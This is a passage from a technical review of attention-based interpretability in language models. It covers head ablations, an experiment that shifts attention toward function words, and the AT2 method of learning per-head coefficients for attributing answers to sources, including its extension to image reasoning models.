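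The removed heads were also probably not mostly induction heads. These models have 12 to 24 heads per layer, so the top 2% of a layer amounts to one head, and the method removes one from every layer even if the layer has no induction head. In the smallest natural-text model, only 3 of the 12 heads selected this way had a positive induction score. The ablation also did not exclude function vector heads from removal. Since the evaluation used the kind of task on which those heads matter most, removing them could account for much of the damage.

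The synthetic data made the models slightly worse at predicting natural text. At 1 billion parameters, perplexity was 14.9 with synthetic sequences and 14.1 without them. This general loss of quality may partly explain the larger model's disadvantage on the function tasks.

### Shifting attention and checking the output

Another test redirects attention without changing the prompt or removing heads. In the July 2026 experiment described earlier, Dangal and Shakya shifted attention toward function words and punctuation in every head and layer. These tokens received 16–24% more attention, but this brought no consistent benefit.

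That percentage corresponds to a small absolute change. In OPT-1.3B, a language model with 24 layers, the average weight on such a token five positions back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131. Dangal and Shakya checked the shift only at this distance, while many of the behavioural tests involve tokens 40 to 90 positions back. They acknowledge that sinks could have absorbed the added attention there, so a null result at long range may mean that the intervention hardly moved any attention.

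The result for OPT-1.3B was mixed. At distances of 10 to 30 tokens, the performance measure improved by 1.6 percentage points on average, with a maximum of 2.8 at 15 tokens. From 40 to 90 tokens, it worsened by 0.3 points on average. Attention did affect the output, although the average over all distances was close to zero because it combines effects in opposite directions.

Dangal and Shakya compare this with a second experiment, in which they inserted commas between content words, approximating clause boundaries. At a distance of 80 tokens in GPT-2, the commas reduced the probability of the target word by 0.007, whereas random content words inserted at random positions reduced it by 0.029. They infer that function words help through what the model computes at their positions rather than through the attention those positions receive. But the two conditions differ in both the inserted tokens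 and their positions, so position could explain the difference. They also assume that the vectors at existing function words stayed fixed during the attention shift, but they changed attention in every layer, so those vectors would have changed as well.

Applying the same shift in attention toward function words to all heads tests whether more attention to those words helps in general. It cannot show whether a particular head's attention matters, because an improvement in one head may cancel damage in another. Applying the shift to one head at a time, and checking how far that head's attention weights moved, would be more informative.

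### Learning which heads to trust

Ablation can also show how to use attention weights better. Cohen-Wang and colleagues observe that some heads' attention is much more informative than others'. They give a language model a report on an American football match and ask for the length of Neil Rackers' shortest field goal. As the model lists his three field goals, one head in layer 19 attends strongly to the three correct distances, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attend to apparently unrelated words. Averaging over all heads mixes the useful weights with many useless ones.

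Their method, AT2, learns one coefficient for each head. It estimates the influence of a source $s$, which can be a token, a sentence or a passage, as

$$\text{influence}(s) = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, \text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s) ,$$

where $\text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention mass on the tokens of $s$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$, averaged over the tokens of the answer. If all the coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$ are equal, this is plain average attention. To learn better values, the method proceeds as follows:

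1. Take 2,000 example prompts with the model's answers.
2. For each example, mask a random half (on average) of the prompt tokens, and record the new probability of a sentence in the original answer. Do this 32 times.
3. Predict each result by adding up the estimated influence of the tokens that remain.
4. Adjust the coefficients so that the predictions correlate as closely as possible with the measured probabilities, after a logit transformation that lets them range over all real numbers.

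Training AT2 takes about as much compute as 64,000 forward passes, where a forward pass is one run of the model without computing gradients. After that, AT2 needs no ablations for new prompts. If the attention weights are already saved, it only has to compute a weighted sum. If they have to be recomputed, the estimate still takes less than half as long as a forward pass and less than an eighth as long as a backward pass. Fitting a separate model of the ablation effects for each answer takes at least 32 forward passes to reach similar accuracy, so after about 2,000 answers AT2 has saved as much compute as its training used.

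Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated AT2 by the fall in the answer's log-probability after removing the five sources with the highest estimated influence, and by the rank correlation between predicted and actual probabilities over many random removals. By both measures, AT2 consistently did better than average attention and a gradient method on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a reasoning model based on Qwen. It was about as accurate as fitting a separate model with many ablations, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself.

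Both measures remove tokens by masking, as AT2's training does, so they test whether AT2 predicts the effects of masking. The researchers also tested whether its estimates could improve the model's answers to questions that require facts from two passages among many distractors. They kept only the passages with the highest estimated influence and had the model answer again. This improved its answers more than selecting passages by average attention or by a separate model fitted with 32 ablations.

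Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, extend the approach to models that reason about images. They divide each image into regions, usually between 16 and 128, and learn one coefficient per head from the effects of masking random sets of regions. Training took about 4.5 hours on a single graphics processor. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, averaged over five types of task, the results were:

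| Method | Correlation with measured effects | Drop after removing the top five regions | Seconds per ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Input gradients | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| Learned coefficients | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

Random scores reach a correlation of 0.31, probably because a sum of positive scores grows with the number of regions left in the image, and more regions generally make the original answer more likely. Average attention does only slightly better. The learned coefficients use the same attention weights and match relevance propagation with about a hundredth of the computation. Kang and colleagues found that replacing the weighted sum with small neural networks did not improve accuracy. Their second model, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, gave similar results,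 with a correlation of 0.41 for average attention and 0.70 for the learned coefficients.

These coefficients correct for differences between heads, but not between tokens within a head. If a head attends equally to a sink and an informative word, both get the same credit from that head, even though the sink may add almost nothing to the head's output. Including the length or direction of each token's transformed value could address this, with some extra computation.

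A high coefficient doesn't show that the model needs the head. Suppose one head passes on information from the relevant words, while another attends to the same words but has value vectors close to zero. The two heads' attention weights are equally good predictors of what happens when those words are masked, so the method could assign the second head a high coefficient even though ablating it would leave the answer unchanged.
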